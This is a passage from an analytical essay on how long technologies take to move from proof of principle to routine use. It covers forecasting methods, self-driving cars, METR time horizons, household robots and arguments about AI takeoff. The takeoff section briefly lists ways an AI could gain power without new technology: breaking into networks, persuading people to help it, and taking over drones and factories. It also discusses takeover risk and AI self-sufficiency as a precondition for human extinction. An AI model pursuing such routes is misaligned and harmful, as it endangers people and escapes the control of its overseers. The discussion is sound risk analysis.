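A forecast based on past lags can depend on which technologies are used for comparison. Suppose researchers demonstrate a small device that generates electricity for a single home, and two forecasters use Gross and colleagues' sample to predict whether it will be in widespread use within 35 years. One treats the device as a replacement for an existing household product. All four finished products of this kind in the sample took 32 years or less, so the answer seems to be yes. The other forecaster gets an answer that seems to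 be no, by treating the device as a new way of generating electricity, because all four of those took 39 years or more.

*The Outside View isn't magic* calls such disputes "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that an example does or doesn't belong in the class. *Multitudinous outside views* raises a deeper objection. A forecaster needs some idea of what similarity means to decide which past events are similar, so the outside view depends on the kind of judgement it was supposed to replace.

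A forecaster can use several reference classes and give each a weight. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends saying "an outside view" rather than "the outside view", as a reminder that more than one is available. *Combining Forecasts* suggests scoring each class out of ten for how many cases it contains and how closely they resemble the case being forecast. In its example, about a book's chances of staying near the top of a chart, the class with the most data was also the least similar.

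*Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* gives a formal rule, which is to weight each estimate by 1/*σ*², where *σ* is its standard deviation, so an estimate with twice the spread gets a quarter of the weight. The rule is optimal if the estimates are independent and unbiased. These conditions fit the two forecasters' problem poorly, because they mainly doubt whether a class is relevant at all, and an irrelevant class gives a biased estimate however many cases it has.

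Averaging the probabilities makes more sense here than averaging the dates, which would also give a strange result. The two classes have medians of 27 and 43 years, which average to 35, but no technology in either class took between 33 and 38 years. Four cases in each class are too few to justify a probability of 0% or 100%, so a forecaster might use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The chance of taking more than 35 years is then 17% for household products and 83% for electricity generation. With weights of 60% and 40%, the combined chance is 43%.

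Forecasters can also ask what caused the lags in each class. The long lives and large units of power stations may have slowed the electricity technologies. A small household device has neither, so the class of household products might get a weight of 80%, which would lower the chance of a long wait to 30%. Forecasters can't rely too heavily on such reasoning, because Bento and Wilson found only weak evidence that simple characteristics predict the length of the formative phase. But it is more useful for the two sides to argue about what caused the lags than about which class the device belongs to.

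The forecaster can then adjust for details of the case, such as firm orders or an unsolved problem with wear. *The Outside View isn't magic* distinguishes two errors in such reasoning. A model may leave out something important, an error people tend to correct when they face the same situation repeatedly. People may also be consistently too optimistic, and experience seldom corrects this. Developers of a new technology are prone to both errors, because they have had few chances to test their models and have good reasons to be hopeful. Adjustments should therefore be modest unless the evidence is strong.

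These replies work less well for a case with no close precedent. If a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other, comparing it with them is only an analogy. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes this criticism of attempts to use the growth of living things, such as fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, to predict how fast AI could change the physical world.

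Epoch AI, a research group, recommends "exploratory engineering" instead, which means using known physics to design a future technology in detail. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around most of the world, about 19 years before anyone achieved it. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose these examples to make its point and that a list of failures might look much worse. For example, nobody has yet built the designs in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, 34 years after it was published. Even a sound design can show only that a technology is possible, not when it will arrive.

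### Extending a trend in cost or performance

If a technology has a long record of measurements, a forecaster can extend the trend instead of comparing lags. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well this works for costs. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they chose dates in the past and forecast later costs by assuming that the average yearly change over the previous five years would continue. They then compared these 6,391 forecasts, which extended up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

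Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a steady drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + average change + random shock

The shocks accumulate, because an unexpectedly expensive year raises the starting point for every later year. If a forecaster looks *τ* years ahead using the last *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With *m* = 5, the sum is 1.2 at one year ahead and 100 at 20 years, so the typical error (the square root) is about nine times as large at 20 years. Using 16 yearly changes instead of 5 cuts the typical 20-year error by about a third.

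The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and the predicted errors matched the real ones well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they also found signs that progress was slightly slower than the trend implied.

The method gives a range of outcomes as well as a single estimate. Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013 and had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year, which points to roughly 15 cents in 2030. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. By their formula, the 95% range for 2030 ran from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. The method can also estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. If a competing product costs a third as much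 as solar modules and its price isn't expected to change, the modules have even odds of being cheaper after about 11 years. A similar comparison between fuel cells and batteries would have helped carmakers in the 1990s.

With ten or more years of data on the right quantity, extending the trend is usually better than consulting a list of past lags. A technology that has worked only once has no such data. A falling cost also doesn't show when a product will be reliable, and the forecaster still has to decide what cost is low enough for routine use.

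The test was also easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether its cost was falling, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. One of the thirteen technologies they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Experts, too, did badly on nuclear power, and for several decades their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

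Trends can also stop when they reach a physical limit. The speed at which computer chips carry out instructions one after another rose for decades, then levelled off in about 2004. *Model Combination and Adjustment* cites a forecast of this break, based on knowledge of physics and computation, as an example of the inside view.

A researcher who later looked into the history reported in the comments on *Model Combination and Adjustment* that the forecast would have been harder to make than it seems in hindsight. Engineers had known since the 1970s that very small transistors would leak current, and the industry warned in its 2001 roadmap that it could run out of known solutions as early as 2003. But its roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 also set speed targets that proved far too high. The researcher found many warnings that progress might stop, but no predictions that it would.

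### How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

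Forecasts about gathering and handling information scored 0.87 on average, and forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The lowest score, 0.50, was for weapons aimed at targets in direct view, a group that included lasers and electromagnetic guns.

Kott and Perconti compare their result with three earlier studies. Albright (2002) assessed experts' 1967 forecasts about the year 2000, Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) revisited 1981 predictions about mental health care, and Fye and colleagues (2013) checked technology forecasts that named a specific year.

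| Study | Years ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | Average score of 0.76 |
| Albright | 33 | About 80% correct for computers and communications, under 50% for other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | 13 of 18 correct |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | 14% correct |

The 14% looks very different from the other results mainly because Fye and colleagues set a harder test. The event had to happen within a margin on either side of the predicted year equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would pass only if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, so one that had arrived in 2005 would also count. Predicting that something will be possible within a generation is much easier than predicting when, which is what a forecast of a lag has to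 do.

The 0.76 score also leaves out technologies the forecasters failed to foresee. Kott and Perconti consider this a serious limitation, since an army can suffer as much from a weapon it didn't expect as from one that never arrives. Some of the forecasts were also easy, such as the one for precision-guided mortar rounds, which were a modest extension of weapons armies already had. Nobody can tell how much skill the score represents without knowing how well a simple rule or an ordinary well-informed person would have done.

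The missing comparison is one of seven reasons Muehlhauser (2019) gave in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for concluding that past exercises teach us little about accuracy. He was looking for evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead, to guide Open Philanthropy's grants. Another reason is that many old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without defining them. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so we often can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had claimed to be 50% sure, which would be accurate, or 90% sure, which would be overconfident.

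Muehlhauser thought the best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts for probabilities on precise questions about elections, growth rates and military spending. Their accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts three to five years ahead, though by less than people often claim. Because the questions were about politics and economics, the results are only indirect evidence about technology.

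A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by naming the technology, the end point, the date and the probability. Readers can check a forecast that a named technology has a 30% chance of being in a fifth of British homes by 2036, but they will need many such forecasts, and at least ten years, to learn whether the forecaster's 30% estimates are reliable.

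## What do the lags imply for forecasts of robots and self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars are the first AI systems to come close to routine use in a physical setting that wasn't set up for them, which makes them the best precedent for other robots. People also made many forecasts about them with specific dates, so we can use their history to test forecasters' rules of thumb.

### From the first motorway drive to a driverless taxi

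In the 1980s the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns built a van that steered itself along a motorway using cameras. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a self-driving vehicle outside Munich. According to Singularity Weblog's *Exponential Technology and the Self-Driving Car*, an Italian car called ARGO travelled 2,000 kilometres on public roads in ordinary traffic in 1998, using two black-and-white cameras and a Pentium PC. It drove itself for about 94% of the distance.

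The American defence research agency DARPA held races for driverless vehicles. In the first, in 2004, the entrants travelled only a few miles through the desert before crashing, according to the Computer History Museum. In October 2005 several vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, the first time any had done so, according to R&D World. DARPA moved the contest to a mock city in 2007.

Google hired some of the leading engineers from these races and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo. In October 2020 Waymo opened a taxi service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

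The 2005 race is the most useful proof of principle, because in the earlier demonstrations a person sat ready to take over. Counting from 2005, the capability lag was 15 years for quiet suburbs and 19 for a dense city. Both are near the bottom of the 15 to 30 years that earlier technologies suggest. Counting from 1987, the lag was 33 to 37 years. Starting later than 2005 is also defensible, since the desert course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic.

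### Scale and safety in late 2026

Waymo served 14 cities by September 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Der letzte Führerscheinneuling, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each area, which add up to at least 3,600 cars, about a third of them around San Francisco.

California publishes the most detailed figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars completed 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But the cars had no passenger for 48% of the miles they drove that quarter. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, so passengers could not yet count on every route.

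The cars had 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters Hubbard compares. This count includes any contact, however minor, so it can't be compared with police records of human crashes. Waymo's own researchers made a fairer comparison using 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The researchers have an interest in the result, but they used crash reports that companies must file with the American government.

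By these measures, driverless taxis are routine inside Waymo's service areas. A passenger needs no training and sees the price in advance. Waymo still operates every car itself, much as Vertex makes every dose of Casgevy.

### What forecasters expected

In 2013 the journalist Timothy B. Lee proposed that a breakthrough in computing typically takes about 30 years to go from the first laboratory prototype to being found everywhere. The computer mouse took about that long. The Dish's *The Laboratory Lag* quotes Lee applying the rule to self-driving cars. Counting from 2005, he expected commercial versions in the 2020s and wide adoption in the 2030s.

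That same year, Brad Templeton, who had advised Google's project, was asked when robotaxis would reach London and named 22 June 2026, partly as a joke. As that date approached, three companies were waiting for regulators to let them start, according to *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars*. Brooks discusses several far more optimistic forecasts on his blog.

| Forecast or hope | Due | What happened |
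|---|---|---|
| A third of American military vehicles drive themselves (DARPA's races) | 2015 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Driverless cars so common that his son won't need a licence (Chris Urmson, who once led Google's project) | 2020 | One service, in some suburbs |
| A million Tesla robotaxis (Elon Musk) | 2020 | None |
| Commercial self-driving cars (Lee) | 2020s | Service opened in 2020 |
| Robotaxis in London (Templeton) | June 2026 | Companies ready, permission pending |
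| Wide adoption (Lee) | 2030s | Not yet due |

Lee's rule was more accurate than the hopes of the people building the cars, as the outside view would predict. But this is only one success, and "the 2020s" allowed a margin of ten years. Lee could also have chosen 1987 as the date of the first prototype, and the rule would then have predicted that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2017.

Whether the second half of the forecast comes true depends on how fast the fleet grows. If it doubled every year from 3,600 cars, it would reach a million in about eight years (2034). If it grew by 50% a year, as rides in California recently have, it would get there in about 2040. Americans own more than 250 million cars, but each robotaxi can replace several of them, so a million robotaxis would provide a noticeable share of city travel.

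### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks argues that bad predictions often come from mixing up four processes that run at different speeds:

- New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype can build up within months. Brooks saw AI agents go from nowhere to dominating the AI advertisements on San Francisco's buses in less than a year.
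- Mass adoption of a well-engineered product takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of use at scale.

The estimate for research fits self-driving cars well, since 18 years passed between the 1987 talk and the desert race. The missed forecasts for 2020 are good examples of hype. But Brooks's research stage ends with a laboratory demonstration and his adoption stage begins with a finished product, so the 15 to 19 years between the race and the taxi service fall in neither stage. Anyone who uses the four scales has to add the capability lag.

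If the 20 years in Brooks's adoption estimate are counted from 2020, mass use comes after 2040, somewhat later than in Lee's estimate. In Gross and colleagues' sample, the median time from first sale to widespread use was 18 years, which would mean 2038. The evidence so far is not enough to choose between these dates. Brooks's 50-year estimate can't be tested on self-driving cars for decades, and he supports it with a short list of successes, such as electrification and container shipping.

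### How long after the first success does reliability come?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives agents tasks that skilled people have also done, mostly in software. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to get from there to higher reliability. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work. If its 50% horizon is *T*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

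*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

so the longest task it can complete with probability *p* is

*t* = *T* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

For 99% reliability, this works out at *T*/69. An agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the formula can be used to forecast the lag. Since 69 is about 2 to the power of 6.1, the horizon has to double about 6.1 times before an agent can do with 99% reliability what the best agent now does half the time. METR's fit to models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That makes the lag for software tasks about 2.2 years. Ord originally estimated four years, because METR's doubling time was seven months when he wrote.

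Driving has improved much more slowly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated a time horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system from the average distance it drove before the driver had to take over. That horizon doubled about every 20 months.

| Reliability required | Longest task, as a share of the 50% horizon | Lag if horizons double every 129 days | Lag if they double every 20 months |
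|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 7 months | 2.7 years |
| 90% | 1/7 | 1 year | 4.5 years |
| 99% | 1/69 | 2.2 years | 10 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 3.3 years | 16 years |

The Tesla figures come from surveys and tracking apps, and owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. But Waymo seems to have had a long lag too. It has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, three years before it opened its Phoenix service and seven years before it opened to everyone in San Francisco.

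Waymo's current figures illustrate the formula. In California, its cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in two successive quarters, even though the amount of driving changed, which is roughly what a constant rate would produce. At that rate, a car has a 50% chance of driving 141 miles without help and a 99% chance of driving 2 miles without help. About 2% of rides of the average length, 4.25 miles, would include a stop. Waymo can still run a service because a stopped car is usually safe and a person can resolve the problem quickly. Robots can therefore reach routine use sooner if they typically fail by pausing to ask for help.

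### Where the constant-failure model fits badly

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always completed about a third of these tasks, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute carried the same risk of failure, it would have had the same chance of success on all tasks of the same length. Much of the failure instead came from particular tasks that the model couldn't do even if it tried again.

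In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. A more flexible formula, with an extra number *k* for how the risk changes during a task, fits the data better:

*t* = *T* × [ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)]^(1/*k*)

When *k* is 1, this model is the same as the original. For AI agents *k* is about 0.6, so the risk of failure is highest at the start and then falls. Agents therefore do better on long tasks than the original model predicts, and worse on short ones. With this value of *k*, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, and the lag for software tasks grows from 2.2 years to 3.6. The curve METR uses fits the data about equally well but gives a 99% horizon roughly 20 times longer, which cuts the lag to about two years. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

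People have a *k* of about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks, possibly because they are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. Ord had earlier suggested that the human curve may also fall more slowly because it combines people of different ability. Weaker people fail early, so the average risk of failure among those who remain falls even if each person's risk is constant.

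The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A lag calculated from a single doubling time does not account for this difference.

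The trend looks more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in human completion times changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such errors are plausible for long tasks because METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

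Benchmarks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared METR-style projections with the time horizons OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the projections come from a general index of AI ability, not direct tests, but the index alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

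### Robots that handle objects

A video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show the failed takes, how long the task took or whether a person was controlling the robot. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people operated them remotely. A year later, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home humanoid and planned to have staff guide it remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

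Even a careful test can leave out something a user needs. In 2010 researchers at Berkeley tested a robot on 50 towels it had never seen. It folded all 50, but took about 25 minutes per towel. The robot was already reliable with one kind of object on a clear table, but it was too slow for any laundry to use.

By 2025, companies were reporting longer runs. Dyna Robotics said in April that its robot arms had folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, 99.4% of them correctly. Physical Intelligence reported in November that one robot had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and another had folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. Training the robots on their own attempts and on human corrections had roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks.

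The napkin robot could work all day because its tasks were independent. A badly folded napkin goes back in the pile, so about five failures in 850 made little difference. If one failure had ruined the whole batch, the robot would have had less than a 1% chance of finishing. The steps in cooking a meal or clearing a kitchen depend more on one another, since a dropped glass has to be swept up before the work can continue.

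Factory and warehouse work has produced the best field data. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours of running. The target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly. At 72 parts an hour, a robot that just met that target would misplace about seven parts in a ten-hour shift. The same month, Agility Robotics said its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia. These robots repeated one job in a space laid out for them, and companies choose which results to publish.

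The capability lag may already be ending for robots in a few repetitive jobs, but household robots are much nearer the start of it. The proof of principle for general housework arguably came in April 2025, when Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data. The robots still made frequent mistakes.

### Why software is a poor reference class

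AI can now improve on a purely digital test faster than any physical technology has improved. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9% for the model of that name. Scores depend a good deal on the setup, since the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

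Eight months is a very short time to go from near-total failure to a high score, but a high score on a game is closer to proof of principle than to routine capability. Several features of the test also helped. A model can play thousands of games at once, the computer scores each one immediately, and a lost game damages nothing. A robot practising with real dishes can't practise faster than real time, needs someone to reset the kitchen, and wears out its joints.

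The same difference appears within software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but remained weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can easily check the answer, such as whether a program runs, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as whether a kitchen is clean.

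A low starting point affects a forecast differently from slow progress. In 2025 METR found that agents operating computer screens had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but that both were growing at about the same rate, which put screen use only about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system was improving several times more slowly, so it was falling further behind the software models. Robot manipulation might follow either pattern, and we can't tell which from a few impressive demonstrations.

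### What could shorten the lag for robots

Simulation lets a robot practise without breaking anything, and thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. It has worked well for walking, because engineers can model a rigid foot on hard ground fairly accurately. Cloth, food and slippery objects are harder to model, and a robot can learn a trick that works only in the simulator. Brooks argued in a 2025 essay that video of people working won't teach robots to handle such things either, because it doesn't record what the people's hands feel.

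A commercial fleet produces evidence as it operates. Waymo's cars in California now drive 275 million miles in about two years, which would be enough to prove them safe if there were no deaths. Early test fleets would have needed decades to drive that far. Companies can gather evidence this way only once a machine is good enough to sell or to run under supervision, so the earliest robots benefit least. Companies may get around this problem by starting with factory jobs, or by using remote operators whose corrections become training data.

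Robots can also share what they learn. In 2023, 21 institutions pooled data from 22 types of robot, and a model trained on all of it succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods individual laboratories had developed for their own machines. Waymo's expansion suggests that extending a shared system can take months even when building it took years, as with gene editing for single patients. The company took more than a decade to open in its first city, but on one day in September 2026 it began opening in three, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Diego or Tampa could book a ride. In late October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

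If household robots take as long as self-driving cars did, 15 to 19 years, counting from 2025, a robot will be able to clean an unfamiliar kitchen as dependably as a paid cleaner in the early 2040s. There are good reasons to expect it sooner. A broken plate matters much less than a crash, AI models are far better than they were in 2005, and a robot can ask for remote help. But kitchens vary more than roads, and robot hands wear out. The second half of the 2030s is a reasonable central guess. Robots that do a single repetitive job in a factory or warehouse should be in routine use well before then. The date for kitchen robots could be several years earlier if AI systems take over most robotics research and companies can build and test the hardware quickly enough to keep up.

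## What do the lags imply for arguments about AI takeoff?

Human researchers did almost all the work of developing the technologies in the historical record. If AI systems far more capable than people take over research, the next technology may arrive much sooner than past lags suggest. Some forecasters expect the capability lag to shrink to a year or two. Others think most of the delay comes from slow experiments, factories and institutions, which even a brilliant researcher can do little to speed up.

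### Which premises need new physical technology

Epoch AI quotes a bold version of the takeoff argument from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. She expects superhuman AI agents to invent technologies far faster than people could. She thinks that after a year or two of this, they will probably develop something like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly light speed. Only some of the claim's premises involve building anything new.

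| Premise | Does it depend on new physical technology? |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over AI research | No |
| They soon produce AI far more capable than human experts | Mostly not, though more chips and power would help |
| That AI designs powerful new physical technologies | Only if the designs require new experiments |
| It gets the designs working within a few years | Yes |
| The technologies transform the world, or give their owner decisive power | Yes |

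Past lags have little bearing on whether AI can automate AI research. An AI system could also gain power without any new physical technology, for example by breaking into computer networks, persuading people to help it, or taking control of existing drones and factories. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that time at around 10% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He argues that people might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. He may be wrong, but the slow progress of fusion and fuel cells is not evidence against his view.

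The lags matter more for the claim that AI might kill everyone. An AI that did so while it still needed people to run power stations and chip factories would not last long. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI will be "self-sufficient", meaning able to maintain and expand its own hardware if every human died. Cotra considers self-sufficiency a requirement for AI to cause human extinction. Reaching it would take robots, mines and factories that don't yet exist.

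### Why the lags might persist

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, the first practical one, pumped water out of mines. *Big tech transitions are slow* (Jason Crawford, Roots of Progress, 2024) describes how long other uses took. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to power ships and trains. Early engines moved back and forth instead of turning a wheel, burned so much fuel that they made sense mainly at coal mines, and were far too heavy to put on a vehicle. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen because steam engines never became light enough for soft soil.

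Similarly, inventors had electric motors by the late 1800s, but the motors transformed factories only about fifty years later. Owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and then rearranging the building around the flow of work. Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will also take decades.

The national figures fit this pattern. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's economic gains came only after 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's engine. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu compares the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power grew enormously, but other changes may have mattered just as much.

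*Horses* (2025), a short essay on AI reposted by Conffab, draws a different lesson from the same history. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for two hundred years, with no visible effect on horses for the first 120. Between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. This is compatible with Crawford's account, since a technology can improve slowly for generations and still replace its rival quickly once it is good enough. AI models are improving much faster than 20% a decade, so the slow period before replacement could be far shorter.

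Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case for slow change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. They argue that the later stages can go no faster than people and organisations can adapt, which may take decades where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan defended this view against Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, in Bankless' *AI Debate* (2025).

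Most of this evidence concerns the adoption lag, and AI-run companies could avoid some of that delay by building new factories instead of converting old ones. The evidence is less relevant to whether an AI system could develop one dangerous technology for its own use. The heavy, wasteful steam engines are more relevant to that worry, because they couldn't yet do the later jobs at all. But they mostly needed better engineering, which more and better engineers might have supplied sooner.

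### Why they might shrink

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a more optimistic view in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't expect this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to transform the world in days, because cells grow at a fixed speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Sometimes the necessary data don't exist, or the law requires a trial.

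Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a task when other things are in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He thinks AI would spend much of its time waiting at first, but could gradually find ways around the obstacles, for example by learning from cells in a dish what researchers now have to learn from animals.

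Dario Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). That is a tenfold increase in the rate of progress, which is not the same as a tenfold cut in the lag. If every new treatment still took 11 years from proof of principle to approval, as Casgevy did, no treatment based on a discovery made after such an AI arrived would be approved in its first ten years. So the prediction requires shorter lags as well as more discoveries, unless laboratory results count as progress.

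Amodei supports it with an argument about where biological progress comes from. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, and that together these arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, and many come from small projects that attracted little interest at first. He takes this as a sign that talent is scarcer than money or equipment, and thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. He thinks CRISPR, for example, could have come sooner, because biologists had known of the bacterial system for 25 years before anyone thought of using it to edit genes.

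But that 25-year wait came before the proof of principle. Amodei's evidence is much weaker for the eleven years between that proof and Casgevy's approval, though a cleverer search might not have taken until 2013 to find the stretch of DNA that Casgevy disables.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A reply in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that AI could become vastly more capable than the best human researchers, and questions how anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. This is a fair objection to treating any particular delay as permanent, but it doesn't identify ways around the bottlenecks, and finding one could take years of experiments.

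Work on penicillin and on building with single atoms stalled partly because few people were doing it, and having many AI systems do research would have helped. It would have done much less to shorten the follow-up of patients in the Casgevy trial or a 40,000-hour test of a fuel cell.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing makes the disagreement more precise. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. If a share *f* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed-up is

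1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *s* becomes. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* applies the formula to science and engineering.

| Share of the lag that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | Limit if it takes no time at all | What is left of a 20-year lag at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 14 years |
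| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 10 years |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 2 years |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 10 weeks |

If *f* is 30%, it hardly matters whether the AI is ten times or a million times as fast as a person. Duraisamy guesses 30% for commercial aviation, where companies must build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and replace expensive fleets. He guesses 90% for pure mathematics, where researchers need little equipment and can often check an idea at once. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why people who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about its effects. A tenfold speed-up in medicine, for example, would require *f* to be at least 90% there.

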